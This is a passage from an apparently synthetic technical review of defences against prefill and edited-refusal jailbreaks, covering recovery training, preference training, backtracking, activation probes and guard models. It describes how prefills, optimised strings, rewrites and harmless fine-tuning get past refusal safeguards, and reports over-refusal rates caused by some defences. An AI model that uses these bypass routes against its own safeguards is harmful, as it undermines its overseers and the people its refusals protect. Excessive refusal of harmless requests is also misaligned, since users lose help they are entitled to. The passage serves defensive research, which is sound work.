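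α × E[−log P(r | x, h₁, …, hₖ)] + (1 − α) × E[−log P(y′ | x′)],

where E is an average over examples (and over k in the first term), x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the model's earlier answer to it. The first term covers only the refusal. The harmful words appear as given context, so training doesn't make them more likely. Qi and colleagues set α to 0.2, which gives the harmless examples four times the weight of the others.

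They applied this to Llama-2-7B-Chat, using only 256 sets of request, answer and refusal. The table gives attack success rates before and after.

| Attack | Original model | After recovery training |
|---|---|---|
| Prefill of 5 harmful tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefill of 10 harmful tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| Prefill of 20 harmful tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| Prefill of 40 harmful tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
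| Optimised string added to the request, HEx-PHI | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Optimised string added to the request, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

The prefill results are strong, but all four lengths tested were within the range the model had trained on. The tests also used only one prefill per request, so they don't show how well the model would resist the 115 attempts that Struppek and colleagues made.

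An automated search produces the optimised string, usually by looking for wording that makes a compliant opening likely. Recovery training helps because the model can still refuse after such an opening. An attacker who knew about the training could search for a string that makes a longer stretch of the answer likely, and a test that uses only strings optimised for the opening doesn't measure how well the model would resist that.

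Training also increased the divergence from the base model at later positions, as Qi and colleagues had intended. General quality fell slightly, with the win rate on AlpacaEval, which compares replies to ordinary instructions with those of an older model, dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. Because the instructions are ordinary, AlpacaEval would probably not detect a rise in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

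### The retest at 500 tokens

In October 2025, Zhang and colleagues also ran their deep-resumption test, with 500 harmful tokens, on a version of Gemma-2-9B with deep-alignment training.

| Requests | Refusals, base model | Refusals, deep alignment |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 0.4% | 58.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 0.0% | 56.0% |
| HEx-PHI | 1.3% | 47.0% |
| StrongREJECT | 0.0% | 61.3% |

(The base model here is the ordinary chat version of Gemma, which already refuses direct requests.)

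Zhang and colleagues read these figures as a failure, because the model still failed to refuse about half of the requests. They expect an arms race, with developers training on longer openings and attackers responding with longer ones. But 500 tokens is five times the longest opening in Qi and colleagues' recipe. If the Gemma version followed that recipe, its training still had an effect well beyond the lengths it was trained on, though it refused less often than at 100 tokens, where the rate was about 90%.

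The result at 100 tokens may matter more for an edited refusal, since an edit can be as short as a few words. But an attacker can also type several paragraphs or paste in a long answer from another model.

The protection was easy to remove by accident. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned the model on Alpaca, a collection of harmless instructions and answers, its refusal rate at 100 tokens fell from 90% to 10% after only 50 training steps. Qi and colleagues had reported that their Llama model withstood harmless fine-tuning better than the original did. Both findings can be true if Qi and colleagues measured direct requests, as they did in their other fine-tuning experiments, because a model can still refuse at the start of a response after losing the ability to recover partway through. People often fine-tune open-weight models, so a developer's tests of the original release may be a poor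 guide to recovery in the versions people run.

The evidence on over-refusal is inconsistent. Zhang and colleagues write that deep alignment substantially increases it, often to double-digit rates. But in their table for Gemma, the trained model refused 12.8% of the harmless requests in XSTest, which are designed to sound alarming, while the base model refused 14.0%. On seven ordinary benchmarks, the two models differed by at most half a point. Zhang and colleagues also mention higher over-refusal in Llama-2, which may be the basis for their general claim.

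Recovery training also did little against some disguised requests. AutoDAN, an attack that rewrites the request, succeeded 94% of the time against the deeply aligned Gemma and 92% against the base model.

### Preference pairs from successful attacks

Chae and colleagues used the harmful answers from their insertion attack as training data. For each of 2,000 harmful requests, they marked the model's ordinary refusal as the preferred reply and the answer it gave after the insertion as the rejected one. They then used a classifier to remove pairs in which the refusal wasn't safe or the answer wasn't harmful.

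They trained on these pairs with SimPO, a method that makes the preferred reply more likely than the rejected one by a set margin. Its loss is

−log σ[(β/T) log P(r | x) − (β/T′) log P(h | x) − γ],

where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), T and T′ are the lengths of the refusal and the harmful answer in tokens, β sets the scale and γ is the margin. Dividing by the length turns each log-probability into an average per token.

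Suppose β is 2, γ is 1, and the averages are −0.5 for the refusal and −1.5 for the harmful answer. The expression in brackets is then 1, and the loss is about 0.31. If training lowers the harmful answer's average to −2.5, the loss drops to about 0.05.

The division matters because refusals are short. A 20-token refusal and a 200-token answer that both average −0.5 per token have totals of −10 and −100. Without the division, the refusal would already score much higher than the answer, so the model would learn almost nothing from the pair.

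Chae and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and a version of the Alpaca model. They left out Llama and Qwen models, whose existing safety training would have hidden most of the benefit. The table shows the share of replies that the StrongREJECT judge scored as harmful. The first row uses held-out requests from the same collection as the training data.

| Requests | Alpaca, before | Alpaca, after | Mistral, before | Mistral, after |
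|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic collection | 10.1% | 0.5% | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| JailbreakBench | 52.0% | 15.0% | 44.0% | 22.0% |
| HarmBench | 34.4% | 7.2% | 33.1% | 16.6% |
| AdvBench | 54.0% | 7.9% | 47.7% | 17.9% |

The quality of the rejected answers mattered a lot. When Chae and colleagues took them from another attack, which often produced broken or cut-off sentences, Mistral's average harmful rate rose from 35% to 41%.

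Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. These tests measure knowledge and reasoning, so they wouldn't show whether the models had begun to refuse harmless requests.

These results are for harmful requests put to the model directly. In their main experiments, Chae and colleagues did not try the insertion attack on the models they had trained with its outputs, which would have been the most relevant test here. The training may still offer some protection, because the loss averages log-probability over tokens, so the first word of a 200-token answer has little influence on it. Cutting that word's probability from 0.9 to 0.001 lowers the average log-probability by only 0.03, so training also has to make later harmful words less likely. But no training pair contains a refusal that follows harmful text, and Lyu and colleagues' analysis of a related preference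 method suggests that such training leaves much of the ability to continue a harmful answer intact.

### Deciding before replying

Ma and colleagues designed ShallowDefend for a different threat, in which a user spreads a harmful request over several harmless-looking messages. Their approach accepts that the beginning of a reply has the most influence, so it puts the assessment and decision described earlier there. The decision is a single label, either comply or refuse.

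The training used reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the model's own outputs and training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. One version of the score needs no judge, because the training conversations were built from requests already known to be harmful or harmless. A simple rule gives 1 point if the model's label is correct and a reply follows it, and 0 otherwise. Without the second condition, a model could get the point by writing only a label. In the other version, the HarmBench classifier judges the reply, and the model may also redirect the user safely. Half of the conversations were harmless, to limit over-refusal.

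| Model | Safe replies, five multi-turn tests | Harmless requests refused, XSTest | Harmless requests refused, XSB | General benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 59.9% | 10.0% | 30.0% | 66.3 |
| Llama, scored by label | 90.4% | 20.4% | 54.4% | 66.8 |
| Llama, scored by judge | 92.9% | 21.6% | 50.0% | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.1% | 7.2% | 15.6% | 65.0 |
| Qwen3, scored by label | 93.4% | 26.4% | 56.8% | 64.6 |
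| Qwen3, scored by judge | 87.6% | 16.8% | 42.6% | 64.7 |

Ma and colleagues describe the side effect as somewhat higher over-refusal. That seems too mild for XSB, a second set of harmless requests that tend to trigger refusals, because the label-scored Qwen3 refused more than half of them. In Qwen3, the instructions account for much of the increase in both safe replies and over-refusal. Asking the untrained model to assess and decide raised its safe replies to 71.8% and its refusals on XSB to 37.9%.

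Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, but Ma and colleagues ran those benchmarks as plain text completion, without the chat format, so the models skipped the decision stage. On a test of conversation quality, scores fell for Llama and rose for Qwen3.

Attacks written by people remained the hardest to defend against, and the trained models replied safely to 59% to 75% of them. All the attacks followed fixed scripts, and Ma and colleagues list attackers who adapt to the defence as an open limitation.

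They did test edits to the decision stage, although their defence isn't meant to stop an attacker who can make such edits. They replaced the assessment and decision with fixed text ending in a label of their choice, and let the model write the reply. When the label was to comply, safety fell sharply in the untrained models but stayed much higher in all the trained ones. The label-scored Llama was about as safe as when it made its own decision. Training had therefore changed how the models replied to harmful requests as well as which label they chose.

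This result is encouraging for edited replies because the model still declined after someone overwrote its decision. But the edit changed only the label. The protection weakened in the test described earlier, which kept a refusal label and added the start of a harmful answer. An attacker would presumably do both, writing a decision to comply and then starting the answer, and neither test covers that combination.

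Random sampling, by contrast, hardly affected the decision. Across 1,248 samples per model, the trained models switched from another label to compliance at most 0.2% of the time.

### A trial that did not generalise

A model trained to refuse after one kind of interruption may not learn to refuse after others. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* describes training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmful requests that broke off mid-sentence, each followed by an immediate refusal. The unfinished text was in the user's request rather than the model's reply, but the model had to learn a similarly abrupt switch to refusing.

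The training data used three kinds of unfinished ending, but the model clearly improved on only one of them, giving fewer harmful replies and refusing earlier. It became slightly more dangerous on most of the kinds left out of training. It improved more on complete requests, which weren't the target of the training, than on unfinished ones.

Qwen3-4B did worse. After the training it refused earlier, but it gave harmful replies more often and its writing deteriorated. The paper's explanation is that Qwen3 normally handles a harmful request by reinterpreting it as a harmless one, so training it on blunt refusals worked against its existing safe behaviour.

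For Llama, the paper suggests that the model learned to recognise a distinctive phrase instead of the harmful direction of the sentence, which left it nothing to recognise in phrases common in harmless writing. This is plausible, but the layout of the training data may also have contributed. In the training example the paper prints, a label separates the broken sentence from the refusal, whereas the main experiments seem to have let models continue straight from the broken sentence. If the trained models faced the same test, they had not been trained to go directly from a broken sentence to a refusal. Qi and colleagues' examples avoid this problem by putting the refusal directly after the harmful words.

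The paper's alternative is to make the model stop earlier by adjusting neurons while it runs. Strengthening the neurons linked to sentence endings made refusals come earlier, as described above. The researchers also weakened the neurons linked to continuing, to a quarter of their normal activity. On XSTest, the model then refused more harmful requests and answered harmless ones about as often as before, while accuracy on three general tests changed by less than one percentage point. The main advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on recognising a particular phrase. But it requires extra code during generation, so it has more in common with a running check than with training.

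### Withdrawing text already written

Recovery training teaches a model to refuse after a harmful opening, which stays in the reply, but a model can also learn to discard the opening. *Backtracking Improves Generation Safety* (2024) describes training a model to produce a special reset token when its partial response is unsafe and then start the reply again. The user sees only the text after the token. The discarded text stays in the model's context while it writes the new reply, which may help it avoid the same mistake.

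The model may reset only once per reply. This seems to be enough in practice, because the paper reports that replies after a reset are almost always safe. The difficulty is therefore getting the model to produce the reset token at all. The token competes with every other possible next token, as the first word of a refusal does. Its probability could be low after an edit that commits the reply to an answer, and a person running the model can forbid it.

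Starting again also wastes a lot of text if only one sentence in a long reply is unsafe. BSAFE, the method in *Backtracking for Safety* (2025), lets a model return to any earlier point and replace only the unsafe passage. *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) shortens the procedure further by having the model output the type of violation and then how far to go back. The same paper reports that a model trained with BSAFE's data gave significantly worse answers on a general chat benchmark than an ordinary instruction-tuned model, according to an automated judge. The comparison comes from the developers of a competing method, so an independent test would be more convincing.

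Partial replacement suits a reply that is mostly acceptable. In an edited refusal, the inserted words may be the only unsafe part, so a model that went back to just before them would be left with its original refusal. This would solve the editing problem, but the model would have to recognise the inserted opening as unsafe even if it did not yet contain anything harmful.

Models that reason before answering can be trained to recover during that reasoning. *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking* (2025) presents RECAP, which starts the model's reasoning with a flawed passage during reinforcement learning. The passage favours answering harmful requests and refusing harmless ones, and the model has to overcome it in both cases.

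RECAP trains a model to recover from flawed reasoning, which the researchers take from other models that are too compliant or too cautious. Using both kinds is important, because a model that saw only the overly compliant kind could score well by refusing every request. The researchers insert the flawed reasoning only during training, and they report that the benefit carries over to ordinary use. The training task is fairly similar to editing a model's reasoning, but less similar to editing its final answer, which comes after the model has finished reasoning.

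### Would recovery training protect an edited refusal?

The results for recovery training apply directly to any edit that amounts to a prefill. The uncertain case is an edit that keeps some refusal text and adds the start of an answer. Qi and colleagues' training teaches the model to write r after x alone, and after x followed by h₁, …, hₖ. The edited refusal requires it to write r after

x, r₁, …, rⱼ, h₁, …, hₖ,

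where j is the number of refusal tokens left in the reply. The training data contains both parts of this sequence separately, but never together.

Some transfer seems likely, because each part already leads to refusal in the training examples, and surviving refusal words made refusal more likely even in base models. An edit can also be short enough to fall well within the trained depth. If the model has learned to react to harmful content wherever it occurs, a few words of apology before it shouldn't matter much.

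The inserted text may cause more trouble than the apology. Recovery examples contain the beginnings of harmful answers, but an edit can reverse the refusal without containing anything harmful, for instance by giving a reason for a change of mind. In ordinary writing, people who have just explained a change of mind rarely change it back in the next sentence. Kwon found that prefills work mainly through this kind of ordinary continuation, so the reversal could have a strong effect. A model would have to refuse twice in one reply, but each recovery example contains only one refusal.

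A similar gap exists in the training data of guard models. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examined replies to harmful prompts in two training sets. One had no harmful replies that included a refusal, and in the other such replies made up 0.58% of all refusals. Putting a refusal sentence in front of a harmful reply made all seven guard models in its results change some verdicts from harmful to harmless. Guard models have a different task from chat models, so these results don't carry over directly. But the results show how a model can learn to treat refusal words as a sign of safety when those words almost never appear next to harmful content in its training data.

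The closest evidence from chat models comes from Ma and colleagues, who placed harmful tokens after a fixed refusal and found that training helped Llama considerably and Qwen3 very little. Their models had learned to make decisions rather than to recover from harmful openings, so a deeply aligned model could do better or worse. Lyu and colleagues' test places a short harmful passage after the start of a refusal. Running it on a model before and after recovery training would directly measure how well that training transfers.

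If the transfer turned out to be weak, developers could add the missing examples. The first term of the objective would become

E[−log P(r | x, r₁, …, rⱼ, h₁, …, hₖ)],

with both j and k varying between examples. In the library, j = 3 and k = 3 would give "I am sorry The murderer is", followed by the full refusal. Some examples would need a reversal in place of the harmful words.

The training would also need edited refusals of harmless requests, where the model should go on to answer, much as RECAP includes overcautious reasoning. Suppose the library's assistant wrongly refuses to say who wrote a novel, and a reader deletes half of the refusal and types "The author is". A model trained only on edited refusals of harmful requests might refuse her again. The results with unfinished requests also suggest that the final test should use kinds of inserted text that were left out of the training,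 because a model that succeeds on familiar kinds may only have learned to recognise them.

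## Can a check during generation stop the reply?

The software that runs a model can check the reply as it is generated and stop it when the text turns harmful. Unlike training the model to return to refusing, this doesn't require the model to produce a refusal straight after words that point towards an answer. The check only has to detect that the reply is harmful, and probing results suggest that a model's activations often contain that information even when the model complies.

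### Opening a side branch

Safety training mostly affects the opening of a reply, so a model is most likely to refuse just after the markers that open the assistant's turn. Any-Depth Alignment, a check built by Zhang and colleagues, inserts these markers again in the middle of a reply, which returns the model to the point where its safety training works best.

In the first version, the software pauses at regular intervals and copies the conversation so far, reusing the key-value cache. It adds the opening markers to the copy and lets the model write up to 20 tokens there. If those tokens contain a refusal, the software shows the refusal and ends the reply. Otherwise, it discards the copy and continues the original.

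Suppose the library reader has edited a refusal to "I am sorry The murderer is the". If the model continues from there, the next word may be "butler". In the side branch, the model starts a new turn after this text and would probably write that it cannot reveal the ending. The software would then stop the reply before it named the culprit.

This version needs no training, but it depends on how well the model refuses in the first place. On most of the well-aligned models that Zhang and colleagues tested, it raised the refusal rate above 95% at every depth, but it did worse on a DeepSeek model. They also tried it on Claude Sonnet 4. Its interface doesn't let outsiders insert the markers directly, so they added an extra assistant message after the harmful text. Claude's refusal rate had fallen to between 0% and 15% as the harmful text got longer, and the extra message brought it back to at least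 90%.

### Reading the activations instead

In the second version, the software inserts the same markers, runs the model once and applies a probe to the activations at one of the markers, without waiting for the model to write anything. If the probe classifies the reply as harmful, the software stops it.

When Zhang and colleagues trained probes on the last token of the reply itself, harmful and harmless replies were harder to separate than at the inserted markers. *Bleeding Pathways* found a similar loss of separation as harmful text accumulated. At the markers, the probes classified more than 99.5% of validation examples correctly, and the two kinds of reply became easier to separate as the text got longer. One explanation is that the last token's activations mostly serve to predict the next word, while the activations at the markers are used to start a new reply, which requires information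 about the whole conversation.

A small experiment on Gemma 2 supports this. Zhang and colleagues tracked seven refusal-related internal features across a harmful reply. The features were almost inactive during the harmful text and became active at the inserted markers. But this was a single example, and the tool that identified the features was built for the base version of Gemma, not the chat version.

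On nine open-weight models, the probe flagged close to 100% of harmful replies, from the shortest prefills tested up to 2,500 tokens. It also worked on the DeepSeek model, where the side branch had done poorly, so that model's activations distinguished harmful replies even when it didn't go on to refuse.

However, the probe in this test could have learned to recognise one model's style as well as harmfulness. According to the paper's appendix, the harmful replies used to train the probe came from a GPT model with its safeguards removed, apparently the same model that wrote the test prefills, though the requests were different. A separate test, in which the models wrote the harmful text themselves, makes it unlikely that style explains most of the result.

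### Comparison with self-assessment and guard models

Zhang and colleagues compared their checks with self-assessment and guard models. In self-assessment, the software asks the same model whether its previous response was harmful. Guard models are separate models. The two strongest in the comparison were Meta's Llama Guard 4, with 12 billion parameters, and IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3, with 8 billion. The table shows how often each check caught a 500-token harmful prefill on Gemma-2-9B, and how often it flagged replies to harmless requests.

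| Check | AdvBench | JailbreakBench | HEx-PHI | StrongREJECT | Harmless, XSTest | Harmless, worst of seven ordinary benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-assessment | 99.2% | 95.0% | 95.0% | 98.7% | 20.6% | 3.4% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 94.6% | 91.0% | 93.0% | 94.9% | 1.3% | 13.2% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 95.6% | 98.7% | 8.6% | 3.1% |
| Side branch | 90.8% | 85.0% | 79.2% | 93.6% | 6.2% | 0.6% |
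| Probe at inserted markers | 100% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

All five checks did far better than deep alignment on the same prefills. Asking the model whether its reply was harmful worked better than the side branch on all four sets of harmful requests, but it raised many more false alarms on XSTest. Self-assessment failed on models that reason before answering, because they need to write a long text before reaching a useful verdict.

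The last two columns count only the times a check raised a flag. Gemma refuses 14% of XSTest's harmless requests even with no check running, so users would be refused far more often than the probe's 0.4%. The probe adds little to this over-refusal and doesn't remove any of it.

False alarms can also build up over a long reply. If each check had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, a harmless 2,500-token reply checked every 25 tokens would have a 9.5% chance of being cut off. Real errors are probably correlated, which would lower the figure. Zhang and colleagues ran the checks repeatedly and counted a reply as flagged if any check flagged it, so their rates already include this effect, but their detailed results on harmless text stop at 600 tokens.

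### When the model writes the harmful text itself

A 500-token prefill gives a check plenty of obviously harmful text to read, but an edited refusal may contain only a few supplied words before the model writes the rest. A second set of results from Zhang and colleagues is closer to an edited refusal in one respect, because the models wrote the whole reply. They used four attacks that change the request by adding an optimised string or rephrasing it, and ran each check every 25 tokens. The table gives the average attack success rate on 50 AdvBench requests.

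| Model | No check | Self-assessment | Llama Guard 4 | Granite Guardian 3.3 | Side branch | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 47.0% | 2.0% | 10.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% | 1.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.0% | 0.5% | 14.0% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 2.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 76.5% | 0.5% | 9.0% | 0.5% | 19.5% | 2.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.0% | 62.5% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 31.5% | 5.0% |
| Ministral-8B | 98.0% | 35.0% | 9.5% | 0.0% | 60.0% | 2.0% |

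The two checks that rely on what the model writes, self-assessment and the side branch, were unreliable on Qwen2.5 and Ministral. The probe remained reliable on all five models, which is the best evidence that it detects more than the style of its training data.

Zhang and colleagues' claim that the probe matches or outperforms strong guard models holds for Llama Guard 4, but Granite Guardian let through fewer attacks than the probe on four of the five models here, and on all five when they repeated the test with JailbreakBench. Granite Guardian also flagged far more harmless requests on XSTest, so its lower attack success may partly reflect a greater tendency to flag anything. The scoring favours a check that flags more often, because it counts every unflagged attack as successful, whether or not the reply was harmful.

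### What the checks cost

The probe's clearest advantage is that it needs less time and memory than a guard model. For a 10,000-token reply, a guard model with 8 billion parameters needed almost 500 milliseconds and 938 megabytes to process the text. The probe reuses the key-value cache, so each check needs about as much time and memory as generating one more token, roughly 25 milliseconds and 2 to 3 megabytes regardless of the reply's length. Checking every 25 tokens adds about 4% to the generation time.

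The side branch takes more compute because the model writes up to 20 extra tokens at each check. With a check every 100 tokens, it writes up to 20% more text than the user sees, and with a check every 25 tokens, up to 80% more.

The comparison is slightly unfair to guard models, since a guard could keep its own cache and process only the new tokens at each check. This would cut the delay but still require memory for a second model and its cache. In practice, many services run a guard only after the reply is complete, when the user may already have read it.

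### Results after further training

Fine-tuning on harmless data quickly removed a deeply aligned Gemma's ability to recover from harmful prefills, but the probe was much more stable. After 1,000 steps of fine-tuning on Alpaca's harmless instructions, the probe still detected more than 99% of 100-token harmful prefills. After fine-tuning on harmful data, it detected about 90% on Gemma-2-9B and nearly all on Llama-2-7B.

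The results were weaker when the fine-tuned model wrote the harmful text. With the probe running on the original Gemma, AutoDAN, one of the attacks that rewrite the request, had succeeded on 2% of requests. It succeeded on 34% after 100 steps of harmless training and on 50% after 500 steps. Harmless training barely affected Llama-2-7B, where AutoDAN's success rate never rose above 4%.

This fine-tuning stores everything the model learns in a small set of added parameters (an adapter). The software can switch the adapter off while computing the activations for the check and leave it on for the reply. This reduced AutoDAN's success rate on Gemma to 38% at 500 steps, but doubled that of the optimised-string attack from 18% to 36%. Each figure is based on only 50 requests, so some of this is noise, but the results don't support the paper's description of a modest and consistent improvement.

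In the prefill test, the probe reads the same harmful passage however much training the model has had, whereas in the AutoDAN test the model writes the reply, so training changes the text as well as the activations. The AutoDAN test didn't check whether unflagged replies were harmful, so some may have been harmless. Even so, the 99% figure alone gives too favourable a picture, because the fine-tuned model writes most of the answer after an edited refusal, as it does in the AutoDAN test.

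### Training a model to assess partial replies

The checks described so far use what a model has already learned. Jiang and Pan (2025), in *MetaDefense*, instead trained models to assess requests and unfinished replies. They aimed to defend against a customer who fine-tunes a company's model on data that includes harmful examples, then disguises harmful requests with a misleading template.

Their software appends a fixed question to the request, asking whether it is harmful or harmless, and compares the probabilities of the two words as the next token. If "harmful" is more likely, the software declines the request. Otherwise the model begins its reply, and the software later repeats the procedure with a question about the reply so far. The number of tokens the model may write before the next check is

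k = γ × P("harmless"),

where Jiang and Pan suggest a γ of 32. If the model gives "harmless" a probability of 0.9, it writes 29 more tokens, and if it gives 0.6, it writes 19. The reply continues only when "harmless" is the likelier word, so the gap between checks stays between about 16 and 32 tokens, provided that the two words share nearly all the probability.

For training, the researchers cut replies at random points and inserted the question with its correct answer. That answer depended on the whole reply, so a harmful reply counted as harmful from its first token, even if the dangerous part came later, while a refusal of a harmful request counted as harmless. The training data contained 2,500 harmful requests with harmful replies, 2,500 with refusals and 5,000 harmless examples.

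The table shows attack success rates on Llama-2-7B after fine-tuning, averaged over three kinds of customer data. The first column of results is for a model with ordinary safety training and no check.

| Form of the harmful request | No check | Request check only | Reply check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 38.8% | 1.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% |
| Prefix injection template | 78.2% | 3.2% | 10.4% | 1.7% |
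| Role-play template | 58.9% | 7.5% | 32.8% | 7.2% |
| Refusal suppression template | 60.2% | 4.6% | 26.6% | 4.1% |

("Prefix injection" here is a template in the user's request, so the model still writes its reply from the first token.)

Most of the protection came from the request check. Adding the reply check lowered the rates by at most 1.5 percentage points. On its own, the reply check let through 10% to 33% of the attacks, which is clearly better than no check but poor for a check meant to catch replies that have already gone wrong.

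Jiang and Pan's own baseline supports this. A separate classifier that read only the request let through at most 0.9% of the attacks on Llama-2, and for every template it let through fewer than the combined checks did. But it needed a second model, which doubled memory use from 26.3 to 52.6 gigabytes. Jiang and Pan built both checks into one model to avoid this. The combined checks added little delay. Mathematics problems took 3.67 seconds on average, compared with 3.62 for the model with ordinary safety training, and harmful requests took 0.56 seconds because most of the replies ended early.

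The request check wrongly flagged at most 1.4% of harmless requests, but these were film-review, news-classification and mathematics tasks, which don't resemble requests for help with a crime. Jiang and Pan don't report a test on harmless requests that sound dangerous, where false alarms are most likely.

### Reading only the request

Edits to the reply can't affect a check on the activations at the end of the request, because those activations depend only on earlier text. No check on the reply has this advantage. If a monitor classifies the library reader's request as an attempt to learn the ending, its score stays the same however many times someone edits the reply.

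Kwon used a probe in this way and reported that it flagged 100% of the harmful requests under a prefill attack, with no false positives. But the monitor's input is identical with and without the prefill, so the test measures only whether the probe can tell ordinary harmful requests from ordinary harmless ones. Kwon acknowledges this, calling the result "not an empirical detection result". The harmful requests also came from AdvBench, the dataset used to train the probe, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, whose instructions rarely sound dangerous.

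On harder examples, the probe did much worse.

| Requests | Result |
|---|---|
| Harmful, AdvBench | Average score 0.97 |
| Harmful, different wording (XSTest) | Average score 0.49 |
| Harmless, Alpaca | 0% flagged |
| Harmless but alarming (XSTest) | 12% flagged |

The probe flags a request when its score exceeds 0.5, so an average of 0.49 suggests it would miss many of the harmful requests in XSTest. When Kwon trained it on harmful requests from two collections, it became more sensitive, but the share of harmless requests it flagged because they sound alarming rose from 12% to 64%. A probe that works across different kinds of request would need better training data, and Kwon says such a monitor has not been built.

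This helps to explain an apparent conflict with the results on inserted markers. Zhang and colleagues found harmful and harmless conversations hard to separate at the start of a reply, whereas Kwon's probe separated them almost perfectly at the end of the request. Kwon used plain requests, while Zhang and colleagues included disguised ones and judged the overlap partly from a two-dimensional plot, which can hide differences. A request monitor is therefore likely to be most useful when someone asks for something openly harmful and then edits the refusal. It may fail against an attack that rewrites the request, because the rewriting changes the text the monitor reads.

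Kwon also tried to restore refusal by adding the harm direction to the activations at every position instead of only in the reply. The best setting restored 83% of refusals to harmful requests, but it also made the model refuse 40% of harmless ones. The harm signal was more useful for deciding whether to stop a reply than for changing it.

### Rewriting the reply as a whole

A different approach keeps the reply but revises it before anyone sees it. Yuan, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-time Alignment in Continuous Space*, adjust all the positions in a reply at once, guided by a reward model, which is a separate model that scores how good a reply is. They aim for replies with probability proportional to

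P(y | x) × exp(α R(x, y)),

where P(y | x) is the model's usual probability for reply y, R is the reward model's score and α sets how much that score counts. The program starts from a reply the model has written and represents each position by the scores the model gives to every possible token. It then changes those scores in small steps, with some random noise, towards replies that the model finds likely and the reward model rates highly. After a fixed number of steps, it turns the scores back into words.

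The usual alternative, best-of-N, has the model write N replies and picks the one with the highest reward. This works poorly after a prefill because every candidate continues from the same harmful opening. If each continuation has a 1% chance of being safe, 32 attempts have about a 28% chance of including a safe one. Revising the reply directly doesn't depend on sampling a safe candidate.

Yuan and colleagues tested both methods with harmful prefills of three lengths on 50 AdvBench requests. With their method, the attack never succeeded against Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whereas best-of-N failed more often as the prefill got longer. On the base version with a seven-token prefill, their method reduced the attack success rate by 86% relative to best-of-32.

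The result is relevant here because seven tokens is about the length of a small edit. But it comes from a model with only 1 billion parameters, and no successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a true success rate as high as nearly 6%. The method also has to finish revising the reply before the user sees any of it. In a timing test with an 8-billion-parameter model, revision took 4.7 to 9.2 seconds per reply and needed a second model for the rewards.

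### What each check would miss

The checks differ mainly in which text they read and how soon they read it.

| Check | What it reads | When it runs | Main gap in the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request probe | Activations at the end of the request | Once, before the reply | Misses harmful requests with unfamiliar wording, and harm that appears only in the reply |
| Trained assessment | The request, then the request and partial reply | Once, then every 16 to 32 tokens | The reply check is weak without the request check |
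| Side branch | The start of a new reply after the text so far | Every 25 to 100 tokens | Misses replies to which the model itself wouldn't object |
| Probe at inserted markers | Activations after the text so far | Every 25 tokens in the attack tests | Weakened on one model after harmless fine-tuning |
| Self-assessment | The model's own verdict on its reply | Every 25 tokens in the attack tests | Unreliable on some models, especially those that reason first |
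| Guard model | The text of the request and reply | Every 25 tokens in the attack tests | Llama Guard 4 missed 9% to 14% of attacks on average |

Any periodic check also misses what the model writes between checks. In the library, a single word gives away the ending, so a check 25 tokens later is too late. Detailed instructions for something dangerous are usually much longer, so stopping them after 25 tokens would prevent most of the harm. For edited replies, an extra check just before generation resumes would make sense.

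None of these studies tested an edited refusal. For a plain harmful request, the request checks should work as well as they do without an edit, because they never read the reply. The side branch also has a good chance of working, because it returns the model to the start of a turn, where the model usually refuses such requests. Checks that read the partial reply are harder to predict. In Jiang and Pan's training data, every refusal was labelled "harmless", and the replies labelled "harmful" came from a separate set of harmful answers. A reply that begins by declining and then starts to answer belongs to neither group. *When Refusal Looks Safe* found that guard models made mistakes on such replies. Anyone who relies on a reply check should therefore train and test it on them.

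The studies also don't report tests against an attacker who knew about the check and tried to avoid it. Zhang and colleagues used attacks designed to make a model comply, and a check usually looks stronger when the attacks don't target it. Jiang and Pan went slightly further by using templates left out of their training, but those templates weren't designed to mislead the assessment. The low attack success rates in this section therefore apply only to attackers who did not adapt to the check.

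## What protection remains when the attacker runs the model?

An attacker who runs the model locally can leave out the checks that a user of a hosted service would have to get past. The same open-weight model can therefore be well protected on a company's servers and poorly protected on the attacker's computer.

On a hosted service, the user controls the request and can also supply a partial response if the interface accepts one. A local user also controls the software that runs the model and can change the weights. The developer who published the model does not control local copies or the other companies that host it.

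| Where the defence sits | Example | Who can remove or avoid it | Does it work after a mid-response edit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting interface | Rejecting partial responses | The host can remove it; users can avoid it by going to another host or running a local copy | Yes, because it prevents the edit on that host |
| Generation software | A probe or guard model that reads the reply | The host, or anyone running a local copy | Probably, but the main studies didn't test edited refusals |
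| Model weights | Refusal or recovery training | Anyone with a copy, by changing the weights | Ordinary refusal training often fails; recovery training helps against short prefills |
| Training data | Leaving out dangerous documents | Nobody can switch it off, but a user can supply the missing information | It should, for knowledge the model never learned |

The first two defences don't come with the downloaded weights, so a local copy lacks checks like the ones Zhang and colleagues built unless its user installs them.

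### Which hosts accept a partial response?

DeepSeek, which develops and hosts open-weight models, accepts partial responses through a beta version of its API. In its undated guide, *Chat Prefix Completion (Beta)*, the user supplies the beginning of the assistant's message and the model (DeepSeek-V4-Pro in the example) writes the rest. DeepSeek's *Chat Completions API* reference page also describes a field for the reasoning that precedes the reply, so a user can supply reasoning as well as part of the answer.

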